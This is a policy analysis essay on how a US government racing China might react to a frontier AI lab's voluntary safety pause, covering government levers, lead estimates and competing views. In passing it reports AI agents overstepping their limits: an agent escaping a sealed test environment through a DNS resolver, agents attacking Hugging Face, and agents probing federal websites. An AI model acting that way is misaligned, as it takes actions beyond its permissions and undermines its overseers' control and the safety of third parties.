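# How governments racing China on AI might respond to a lab's safety pause, and whether its rivals would gain

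## What a lab's pause is and what a government can do in response

In a safety pause, an AI developer temporarily stops training or releasing more capable models because it thinks its safeguards are no longer adequate for the risks. Only a handful of companies, called frontier labs, train the most capable models, and many officials in Washington see the American ones as competing with China on the country's behalf. When one of them pauses, the government could treat the decision as evidence that the technology has become dangerous. It could also see a setback in that competition, in which case the obvious response is to support the companies that kept going.

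OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models on September 25, 2026. Five days earlier, one of its AI agents (a model that carries out tasks over many steps on its own) had escaped from a sealed test environment. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent found it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send queries to a public chatbot. This was the company's second pause in three months. The first lasted two weeks and came after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

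OpenAI announced the September halt hours after disclosing that other agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites, as Condon reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). In the same week President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping of China to share information on AI dangers, and later told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes" while it led China. Condon doesn't present either as a reply to OpenAI, but Trump took both positions within days, and each fits a different reading of a pause. The halt lasted about four weeks. On October 23 OpenAI said it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

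### Kinds of pause

People use the word "pause" for several quite different acts, and officials would have something different to react to in each case.

A full halt stops all work on more capable models. OpenAI's September decision comes closest. It stopped training of the most advanced models and all running of the most capable ones, with no end date. Such a pause is about as visible to officials as a pause can be, because it has a specific date and a stated reason.

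A delay to one training run is a much narrower pause. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the company's current products stay on sale during the six-week delay it announced in November 2026. An agency that uses the lab's models therefore loses nothing it already has. But someone who measures national progress by how many months the country is ahead will still count the six weeks as a loss.

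In a withheld release, the model exists but the company restricts who can use it. OpenAI did this in August 2026 with a model called Astra because of its hacking ability, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Officials may want such a capability for themselves, or may want to keep it from others. The government has also requested this kind of slowdown itself. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI, on security grounds, to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and have access approved customer by customer.

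Pacing means slowing the rate at which models become more capable without stopping work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made it the center of a proposal for the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Companies would continue training but take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published two months later, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Officials notice the public campaign for pacing, but a single company that paces itself gives them no event to notice.

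A lab can also do several of these things at once. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's August account of its first halt, describes a two-week stop to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while smaller ones went ahead, and many Astra workloads waited for more secure systems. New monitoring also took computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored work used, and it continues to do so after the restart. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) used the word "pauses" for all of this, so an official who saw only the headline couldn't have told which kind of pause it was.

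### Why a rival is close behind, and what race framing adds

The leading American labs are within months of one another. They buy similar chips from a few suppliers, learn from each other's published methods, and recruit the same people. Amodei writes of asking new hires to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. The dates of recent disclosures roughly indicate the gap. Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit old, hidden flaws in widely used software, as Axios recounts in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the company's own "critical" threshold for hacking ability. These events were four months apart, but the two companies' tests aren't comparable, and a disclosure date is weak evidence of when a lab trained the model.

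A short gap between the top two American labs limits what the country loses when the leader pauses. If the runner-up keeps its speed, the best American model is delayed by the length of the pause or the length of the lead, whichever is shorter. With a three-month lead, a year-long pause delays it by three months. A pause by a lab that wasn't in the lead doesn't delay it at all. In either case, the pausing lab loses progress for the full length of its pause. This is a simplification, and it fails if the runner-up stops too, but it explains why the pausing company has much more at stake than the country does. The government also has another American developer to turn to.

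Whether officials would tolerate three months depends largely on race framing, the view that AI is a contest between nations decided by who is first. In 2025, as federal policy turned away from the Biden administration's approach to regulation, the Senate Commerce Committee wrote that the country that leads in AI will shape the century's global order, so the United States "must beat China in the AI race". In September 2026, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026).

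In the competitiveness reading of a pause, being first decides everything, so any delay could be decisive and a pause by a leading lab is bad news almost regardless of the reason for it. But an official who believes in the race can also worry about the technology. *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that in July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Trump said the administration was weighing controls on AI while warning against falling behind China.

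### The government's levers

Washington has many ways to help or hurt an AI developer:

- Procurement. Federal agencies choose whose models they buy, so they can end one lab's contract and give the work to another.
- Supply-chain risk designation. The government finds that a supplier endangers security, which can bar the company from defense work and press other contractors to drop it.
- Export control. The Commerce Department limits foreigners' access to a technology, and a lab that can't easily screen out foreign users may have to withdraw a model at home too.
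- The Defense Production Act. Under this law the executive can compel companies to accept contracts that are "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense", as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) explains.
- Permits and federal land. Data centers need sites and electricity, and the government can speed up approvals or offer its own land. IFP (2025), the think tank Institute for Progress, proposed "Special Compute Zones" that would reuse energy assets such as retired coal sites.
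- Chip policy. Washington decides which foreign buyers may have advanced chips, and so influences how far behind China is.
- Antitrust enforcement. Competitors that agree to slow down together may break competition law, and the government can prosecute them or give them permission (an antitrust waiver).
- Legislation. Congress can require, forbid or pay for things that no existing power covers, but Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found it divided and inactive on AI.
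- Public praise or blame. This needs no legal authority at all. In September 2026 Trump called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force, as Stanciuc reports.

Of these measures, only procurement, permits, land and contracts under the Defense Production Act can give a rival anything directly. A designation or an export control takes something away from one company, and rivals gain only if its customers switch to them. Antitrust matters mainly when labs try to slow down together.

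The Trump administration has already used export controls against a frontier lab, though in response to a model release, not a pause. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline. The Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the order didn't specify the security concern. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about the Fable release. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

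The government held back an American lab's best models for eighteen days, which suggests that officials don't always put speed first. An administration would probably start with some of the same statutes whether it wanted to enforce a pause or punish one. LawAI's legal memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists the Defense Production Act and the export rules among the most promising existing tools for overseeing frontier models.

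### The chain of events that the worry requires

A pause can backfire through the government only if five things happen in order. Officials must notice the pause, see it as lost ground, have something to redirect (such as contracts, computing power, permits or political backing), and redirect it to other developers. Those developers must then speed up as a result. If any of these steps fails, the government doesn't cause rivals to accelerate.

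A government may not notice a lab's pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned the company's two-week July halt that same month, but OpenAI didn't publish its detailed account until August 18, after the halt had ended. Outsiders may never learn of a delayed training run unless the company announces it. Officials who do notice a pause may take it as a warning, particularly if the lab stopped because its agents had been misbehaving on government websites.

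Even officials who are sure that the country has lost ground need something they can take from the paused lab and give to a rival, such as a federal contract or a pending permit. The lab may have no federal contracts, or its data centers may already have their permits. Someone in government also has to make the transfer. An angry statement from the White House doesn't do that by itself, and switching suppliers takes an agency time and money.

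The last step, from more support to faster progress, gets the least attention and may be the weakest. The support has to make the rival go faster than it would have gone anyway. If a shortage of electricity is holding the rival back, a quick permit could help a lot. If it's already buying every chip it can get with private money, another federal contract would add revenue but might not speed it up.

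For illustration, if each of the five steps had a 70% chance of happening given that the earlier ones did, the whole chain would have about a 17% chance. At 90% per step, it would have about a 59% chance. The steps aren't independent, because an administration committed to seeing AI as a race is more likely both to read a pause as lost ground and to act on that reading. The actual probability therefore depends heavily on who is in office.

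Redirecting a pausing lab's contract to a rival can do damage even if the rival doesn't train its next model any sooner. The pausing lab still loses the contract. Other labs will see that happen, and fear of the same loss might deter them from pausing.

### Redirected support and ordinary market loss

A lab that pauses may lose ground even if no government acts, because customers want the best model available and may switch if a rival releases a better one. Nick Moës, who directs the policy group The Future Society, warned that OpenAI risked being "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing down alone, as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. Fortune (2026) reported experts saying in July that no single company can credibly slow down by itself, because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed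 a petition that cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no lab could slow down alone.

Labs have nonetheless slowed down on their own. OpenAI stopped twice, and around the time of OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic was saying that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down has competitive disadvantages, as Lotz notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). But a pause may also help a lab keep its researchers. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more of them without one. Pauses of a few weeks are probably too short to show which effect is larger.

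Active redirection is narrower than market loss, since it covers only cases where the government moves support *because* of the pause. The two can be hard to tell apart when the government is itself a customer. The test is whether a government with no opinion about the pause would have made the same choice. If an agency runs a normal competition and picks a rival's newer model because it scores better, the lab has suffered market loss, even though public money has moved. It's redirection if the agency drops the lab because officials think it has let the country down.

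The two also call for different remedies. An industry-wide slowdown would stop American labs from taking each other's customers and leave officials with no domestic rival to favor. But the United States would lose more ground to China, because no runner-up would keep going. For a lab acting alone, the danger of redirection depends more on what officials believe about the pause and how much the lab needs from them.

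### Three views of how governments would respond

Predictions of the government's response fall into three groups. Some expect officials racing China to see a pause as a concession and shift their support to developers that keep scaling. Others argue that security agencies have their own reasons to welcome a pause, because they worry about models that can hack, leak or escape control. A third group predicts that officials who thought the work too important to stop would respond to a private pause by speeding up a government-run project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Such a project has had official backing since 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first.

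These are forecasts of what officials would do, which people often confuse with proposals for what officials should do. AI Futures' *Early US policy priorities for AGI* lists a Manhattan project, international coordination and a complete shutdown among the proposed plans, and says that people arguing over them tend to talk past each other.

As forecasts, the three views differ on four questions of fact. The first is whether officials take a lab's stated reasons as information about danger or as an excuse. The second is whether the agencies that know most about the risks have any say over contracts and permits. The third is whether those contracts and permits are large enough to change how fast a rival moves. The fourth is whether another company, the state or, for a while, nobody would take over a pausing lab's work.

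## The view that a pause gives ground to China

### The case in its holders' words

The fullest official statement of this view is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). In its introduction, President Trump's advisers Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio write that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and that the country with the biggest AI ecosystem will write the world's standards for the technology and gain from it both economically and militarily. Trump, in a statement at the front of the plan, describes "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a matter of national security. Rubio wrote in the press release that "Winning the AI Race is non-negotiable" (White House (2025)).

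The argument also depends on China continuing to develop AI while American labs pause. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, and Nicholas Zamiska write in their book *The Technological Republic* that "our adversaries will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about military technology. Karp has a commercial interest in this conclusion because Palantir sells software to armed forces, but many people without such an interest share it. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reports that the American and Chinese governments both see the race as decisive for military, technological and economic power. If so, neither has much reason to expect the other to stop first.

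If both claims hold, China catches up during every month that American development stops. The strongest version of the argument is that the loss could be permanent. AI already helps to build AI, so the country with the best models also has the best tools for making the next ones, and a small lead could grow until nobody can close it. An official who believes this can accept a pausing lab's warning that a model is dangerous and still conclude that an equally dangerous Chinese model, with no American equivalent, would be worse.

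Some people who worry about AI safety also want the US to have a larger lead over China. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, discussed the lead at a security conference in July 2026, and that the company was urging tighter export controls to extend it. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive was campaigning for pacing. These positions are compatible if a country can give up some of its lead to make models safe, because a larger lead allows more time for that work. Much of the disagreement over pauses is between people who would use the lead this way and people who value it for its own sake, who think giving up any of it is a mistake.

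The White House plan also gives a reason not to worry too much about a short pause. It says the main bottleneck is not necessarily the supply of models but slow adoption, especially in large organizations such as hospitals. If national strength depends on how widely people use AI, a lab that delays its next model while still selling its current one does the country very little harm. The race view is more convincing for tasks where only the newest model is good enough, and hacking is probably the best example.

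### How the race view became federal policy in 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked it with another order on January 20, 2025, according to the notes in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Officials could have checked a pausing lab's account of a danger against those mandatory reports, but now they depend more on what the lab chooses to share. The US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tested frontier models, remained in place after the revocation.

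Three days later, the White House issued *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that policy. He gave the budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda it had issued under Biden, and his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The order named no safety program for closure. Each one could continue if officials judged it compatible with dominance, a test that technical research passes more easily than a rule that slows a company down.

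Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy at an international AI summit in Paris on February 11. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said (The Washington Times, 2025). He also warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off (Boston Global Forum, *Four Pillars Roundup*, 2025). More than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025). The speech had no legal effect and didn't end any testing.

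Vance also argued in the speech that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents", a line that the Action Plan later quoted and that is more relevant to pauses. An official who suspects large labs of using safety to hold off smaller competitors may look for a commercial motive behind a pause too. That suspicion fits a pause less well, because a lab that stops alone puts itself at a disadvantage, whereas regulation binds its competitors.

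The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced in June that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and told CAISI to guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules. But the center kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests of dangerous capabilities, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also took on the job of assessing Chinese models and the state of international competition. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie wrote that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name.

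That's mostly right, but Lutnick's examples all concern what people might do with a model, and the escaped agent behind OpenAI's September halt was a different kind of problem. His list was open-ended, so CAISI could still examine such cases, but loss of control wasn't among the risks he put first.

### What the Action Plan kept

The Action Plan of July 23, 2025 contains over 90 policy actions, most of them meant to remove obstacles to building and using AI. It also includes more safety work than its rhetoric suggests. AGORA's archived copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has sections on interpretability (working out why a model does what it does) and evaluation.

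The authors concede that developers often can't explain why a model produced a specific output, and that this makes it hard to rely on AI where lives are at stake. They recommend that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a research program on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, so that the armed forces could make fuller use of AI. This military rationale is a fairly strong basis for safety research, because an official doesn't have to care about safety for its own sake to fund it, but it gives no support to a pause.

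They want CAISI to work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with biological or nuclear weapons. They call for test facilities, meetings of agencies and researchers at least twice a year, and recruitment of leading AI researchers into government. They say that because America leads, the dangers in its models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. By that logic, a lab that pauses because its model is dangerous gives officials early information about the next Chinese model.

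LawAI welcomed the plan's attention to interpretability, evaluations and standards. The work on evaluations also had bipartisan support before Trump took office. In December 2024, a House task force led by a Republican and a Democrat recommended advancing it (House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, 2026). But the plan only recommends this work to agencies. It doesn't require a lab to pass any test before training or releasing a model, and it doesn't describe a result that should lead anyone to slow down.

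State laws were the remaining source of binding rules, and the administration tried to weaken those too. In the plan, the White House advised agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related money, but said Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws". In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a December executive order, Trump wrote that he had revoked "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry" and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened some states' federal broadband funds and asked for a bill that would override state AI laws, with an exception for child safety. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so state safety rules stayed in force unless a court or Congress removed them.

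All of these measures concern rules that governments impose, not a company's decision to stop on its own. The plan leaves at least one related choice to business: whether to release a model openly is "fundamentally up to the developer". An administration could therefore oppose every mandatory slowdown and still treat a voluntary one as a private business decision. The texts from 2025 are good evidence that officials saw AI as a race, but weaker evidence that they would punish a lab for pausing. In September 2026, Trump rejected a slowdown after company leaders had asked for a general one, which is different from a single lab's pause.

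### One lab's lead and the country's

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) distinguishes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The race view treats a company's loss in the first race as its country's loss in the second. We can estimate roughly how far that's true.

Suppose that the leading American lab is *g* months ahead of the next one and pauses for *p* months. The best American model is delayed by whichever is shorter, so the national lead over China shrinks by at most

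$$\min(p, g)$$

months. Take *g* = 2 and a US lead over China of six months, which is roughly what Western experts estimate according to Volz and Metz.

| Who pauses | Loss to the national lead | US lead afterwards | Where the pausing lab stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, 1.5 months | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | Half a month ahead of the runner-up |
| Leader, 6 months | 2 months | 4 months | 4 months behind the runner-up, level with China |
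| Runner-up, 6 months | None | 6 months | 8 months behind the leader, 2 months behind China |

When the leader pauses for six months, it loses its whole lead over China, while the United States loses a third of its national lead. In the last case, an American lab falls behind its Chinese competitors, but the national lead doesn't change. Headlines about the first lab's loss would be accurate, but an official who used them to judge the country's position would greatly overstate how much ground it had lost.

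The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The runner-up keeps going at its old speed. This is the most important one.
- The runner-up is also ahead of China. If *g* is larger than the US lead, a long enough pause puts a Chinese lab in front.
- The pausing lab restarts at its old speed, having gained nothing in the meantime. This probably overstates the loss from most pauses, since researchers keep working. During its halt in the summer of 2026 OpenAI went on with smaller training runs. A lab that lost many of its staff would do worse than the formula predicts.
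- The runner-up doesn't depend on the leader's discoveries. In practice labs learn from each other, so a halt at the front may slow the others a little.
- China's speed doesn't depend on what American labs do. This is doubtful, because Chinese labs learn from American models.

The strongest race argument relies on accelerating progress, which changes the result less than one might expect. If a lab's speed depends on how good its own models already are, a pause still sets it back by *p* months and the limit of *g* still holds. But as progress accelerates, each month of delay means a larger difference in capability, so a two-month gap could be minor in one year and serious a few years later. Supporters of the race view are right that a fixed delay may come to matter more, though this doesn't make one lab's delay equal to the country's.

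So the argument is fairly weak against a pause by one lab with a close domestic rival, but much stronger against an industry-wide slowdown.

### If the pause spreads, or agencies lose the best model

A defender of the race view can reply that pauses won't stay within one company. Employees at other labs may demand the same, and a company that carries on after its rival has declared the technology unsafe takes a risk with its reputation. If several labs pause, the loss depends on which of them ends up least delayed. For each lab, add its original distance behind the leader to the length of its own pause. The smallest total is the most that the country loses:

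$$\min_i\,(g_i + p_i)$$

Suppose the second lab is two months behind the leader and the third is five months behind. If only the leader stops for six months, the country loses two months. If the first two labs stop, it loses five. If all of them stop, it loses six, which would erase a six-month lead over China.

The events of 2026 support this reply only modestly. Anthropic didn't join OpenAI's slowdown in August, and it announced its own six-week delay only in late November, a month after OpenAI's four-week halt had ended. The halt may have partly prompted the delay, but pauses taken in turn set the country back much less than simultaneous ones. If the companies had been exactly level beforehand, the formula gives a combined national loss of about four weeks. Even that is probably too high, since Anthropic was delaying only one run and other American labs were still working.

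The other reply is that an agency can't use the second-place lab's model on the day it comes out, because it has to buy the model, clear it for secure networks and adapt its own software. If switching takes *s* months, the agency's wait for a better model is the shorter of the pause, *p*, and the gap between the labs plus the switching time, *g* + *s*. With a two-month gap, three months to switch and a six-month pause, an agency that relies on the leader waits five months, although the country as a whole is delayed by only two. If the pause lasts only 1.5 months, the agency waits for its usual supplier.

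This harm is real and doesn't show up in the national calculation, but it comes from relying on one supplier, and the government can reduce that reliance in advance. The Action Plan recommended a purchasing system through which any federal agency could "easily choose among multiple models" (AGORA). Agencies also keep the model they already have when a lab stops only training, and they'd be in much more trouble if the lab withdrew that model.

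### How far ahead the United States is

How much any pause would help China also depends on how far behind China is. Most estimates from 2026 put the gap between four and ten months, and much of the variation comes from which tests they use.

Several of the lower figures come from comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its general capability index in the first part of 2026. A Mozilla report also put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Comparing open and closed models is close to comparing Chinese and American ones, though not quite the same. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire judged that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese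 company Moonshot, was probably both the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight one in July.

CAISI (2026) put the gap at about eight months when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, in April. Researchers estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, as if the models were students and the tasks exam questions. They gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, then looked for an American model of similar ability. V4 looked comparable to American models about two months old on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but on CAISI's tests, some of them unpublished, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

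*How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten on private ones, likely because public questions end up in training data or developers tune their models to do well on them. The private tests are probably the better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work, so the lead may be longer than the most quoted figures suggest. CAISI has a mission to promote American AI, which is a reason for some caution, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

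Bloomberg Intelligence measured the gap in performance instead of time. It put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, as ChinaTechNews reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). A percentage like this is hard to convert into months. A test can't show how far apart two models are when both score near full marks. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% on one mathematics test against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 32% against 71% on a set of hacking challenges.

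Security officials would worry most about AI's hacking ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that leading open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier on hacking, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

Kimi K3 shows what such a gap means in practice. Moonshot claimed that the model was comparable to the best American ones. The British and American institutes tested it for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. It was also tested on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It never managed to use one to run code of its choice, while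 the strongest models did so with 20 on average. But it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. A lead of several months therefore has some value, but it only briefly keeps dangerous abilities from others.

There's less agreement about whether the gap is narrowing. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quotes Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who called the gap "narrow and fragile" in September 2026, and the British figures for hacking show it narrowing. On the 17 benchmarks, however, the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek's R1 model. All of these comparisons leave out models that companies keep to themselves. American labs withheld some of their strongest models during 2026, so their lead may be longer than the comparisons show.

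A six-week pause by the leading lab would use up more than a third of a four-month lead, or about a sixth of a nine-month one. The low estimates of the US lead also cast doubt on whether the second American lab is ahead of China. If the four months between Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures about hacking ability reflected the true gap between them, and the US lead was also four months, a long pause by the leading lab would have left the runner-up level with the best Chinese lab. Both numbers are too uncertain to show that this was the case, but the race argument against a single lab's pause would be hardest to dismiss if it was.

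In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the current gap matters less than how large it would be if American labs slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Anthropic's Chhabra put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 without distillation (Seth), which suggests that the derived part is large. Anthropic wants stricter controls on China, so his estimate may be high.

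If every American lab stopped, distillation would help Chinese labs reach the level where the Americans stopped, but it would be much less useful for going beyond it. China could therefore catch up within months without then pulling ahead at the same speed. Cutting off distillation during a slowdown would make the American lead last longer, which is why tilmanr and Schaeffer give it particular attention. It won't be easy, because Chhabra said in July that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week for involvement in distillation and that virtually all of China's leading labs were still doing it.

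## The view that security agencies have reasons to welcome a pause

Security officials have several reasons to welcome a pause. Chinese labs get some of their capability from the United States, and a lead is worth less if a rival can steal it. Officials also worry about models that can break into government networks or that nobody can fully control, and some strategists fear that a country expecting to lose the race would attack the one that was winning. Some of these reasons justify delaying a release much better than they justify stopping training.

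### Stolen weights

A trained model is stored as files of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who copies these files and has enough chips can run the model without paying to develop it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney judge that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) disagree with them about much else but also call security at most labs "remarkably lax".

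If they're right, a lab that trains a better model before it can protect it may be doing part of China's work. Suppose the United States leads by six months, and a Chinese lab obtains each new American model one month after its completion. The effective lead is then one month. A two-month halt that put an end to theft would leave a lead of four months, even if every American lab joined it. With a lead of *L* months, theft after *d* months and a halt of *p* months, the halt pays for itself if

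$$L - p > d$$

The assumption that a halt would end theft is hard to defend. Protecting weights against a determined state could take much longer than any pause so far, and engineers can do much of that work while training continues. If only one lab halts, the others remain exposed, and a thief could steal from the runner-up instead. A stolen model also gives a rival one generation of progress, but not the chips to run it widely or the skill to build the next one. The risk of theft is a strong reason to improve security at every leading lab, but it supports a pause mainly when a lab with weak security is about to train something much more valuable than what it already has.

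### Models that can hack the government's networks

Governments run a lot of old software, so a model that finds hidden flaws is a danger to them whoever is using it. They also depend on the developer to tell them how dangerous it is. Writing for the campaign group ControlAI in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, Bilge (2026) notes that OpenAI reportedly dismantled the team that judges whether its models have crossed a danger threshold. The Financial Times reported this in August 2026, just after OpenAI warned about Astra's hacking ability. An agency that can't rely on a company's own tests has good reason to want time to run its own and to repair its systems before a release.

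But agencies also want this ability for themselves. The National Security Agency (NSA) used Anthropic's Mythos even though the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Such an agency would probably prefer to have a model that few others can use, and a halt in training would prevent it from getting the next one.

Some of the danger comes before release, though. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, so a rule that only delayed public access would not have prevented the attack. Officials who worry about such accidents have a reason to support halting work inside the lab.

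### Systems that nobody controls

Armed forces need tools they can rely on. In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report that wrongly indicated a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to a CNN story recounted in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026).

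The model in this episode was unreliable, but a human stayed in control throughout. A pause in training wouldn't have prevented the failure, and a better model might have made fewer mistakes. The episode is a reason for the military to adopt AI more carefully. A model that doesn't follow its instructions is a different problem, because making it more capable also makes it more dangerous to its owner.

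*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper from the research organization RAND, treats risk management as part of national competition. On this view, the value of AI to a country is its benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and wider disruption. A country could therefore have the most capable models and still gain less from AI than a more careful rival.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes a catastrophe more likely for the winner. They set out the race view as a game in which two states each decide whether to race or hold back. Each gets 3 units if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing, so racing gives a state more whatever the other does. The last row below illustrates the added risk of catastrophe by taking 1.5 units from a state that races.

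| A state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, on the race view | 4 | 2 |
| Race, with 1.5 units lost to added danger | 2.5 | 0.5 |

A state still does better to race if its rival races, but it now does better to hold back if its rival does. Racing is always the better choice if the loss is below 1 unit, and never if it is above 2. The units are arbitrary, but the example shows that the disagreement is about how dangerous officials think racing is and what they expect China to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against a state that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that each state can influence the other's choice.

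### A rival that fears losing

The most unusual security argument is that racing could provoke an attack. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It goes as follows:

1. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, would let a state that had it alone develop weapons fast enough to overwhelm its rivals. It might even be able to neutralize their nuclear forces.
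2. Those rivals couldn't trust a promise not to do so. If the state lost control of its system, they would be in danger anyway.
3. They would therefore try to disable the project before it succeeded. They might begin with cyberattacks that spoil training runs and go as far as destroying data centers.
4. They have the means to do it. Data centers are large and give off too much heat to hide easily, labs have weak security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.
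5. States can foresee all of this, so none of them dares to make a bid for sole control of superintelligence.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. The analogy is loose, since a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM a state acts first. To keep the situation stable, they want governments to agree on steps of escalation, discuss which projects they would find intolerable, and let each other verify what happens in their data centers.

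If they're right, a pause makes an American lab less of a target. But Beijing would have to see the pause and believe in it, and even then it would be little reassured while other American labs carried on. Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the strategy also includes staying competitive, so that nobody else gets to superintelligence first. It is therefore not a call to slow down in general.

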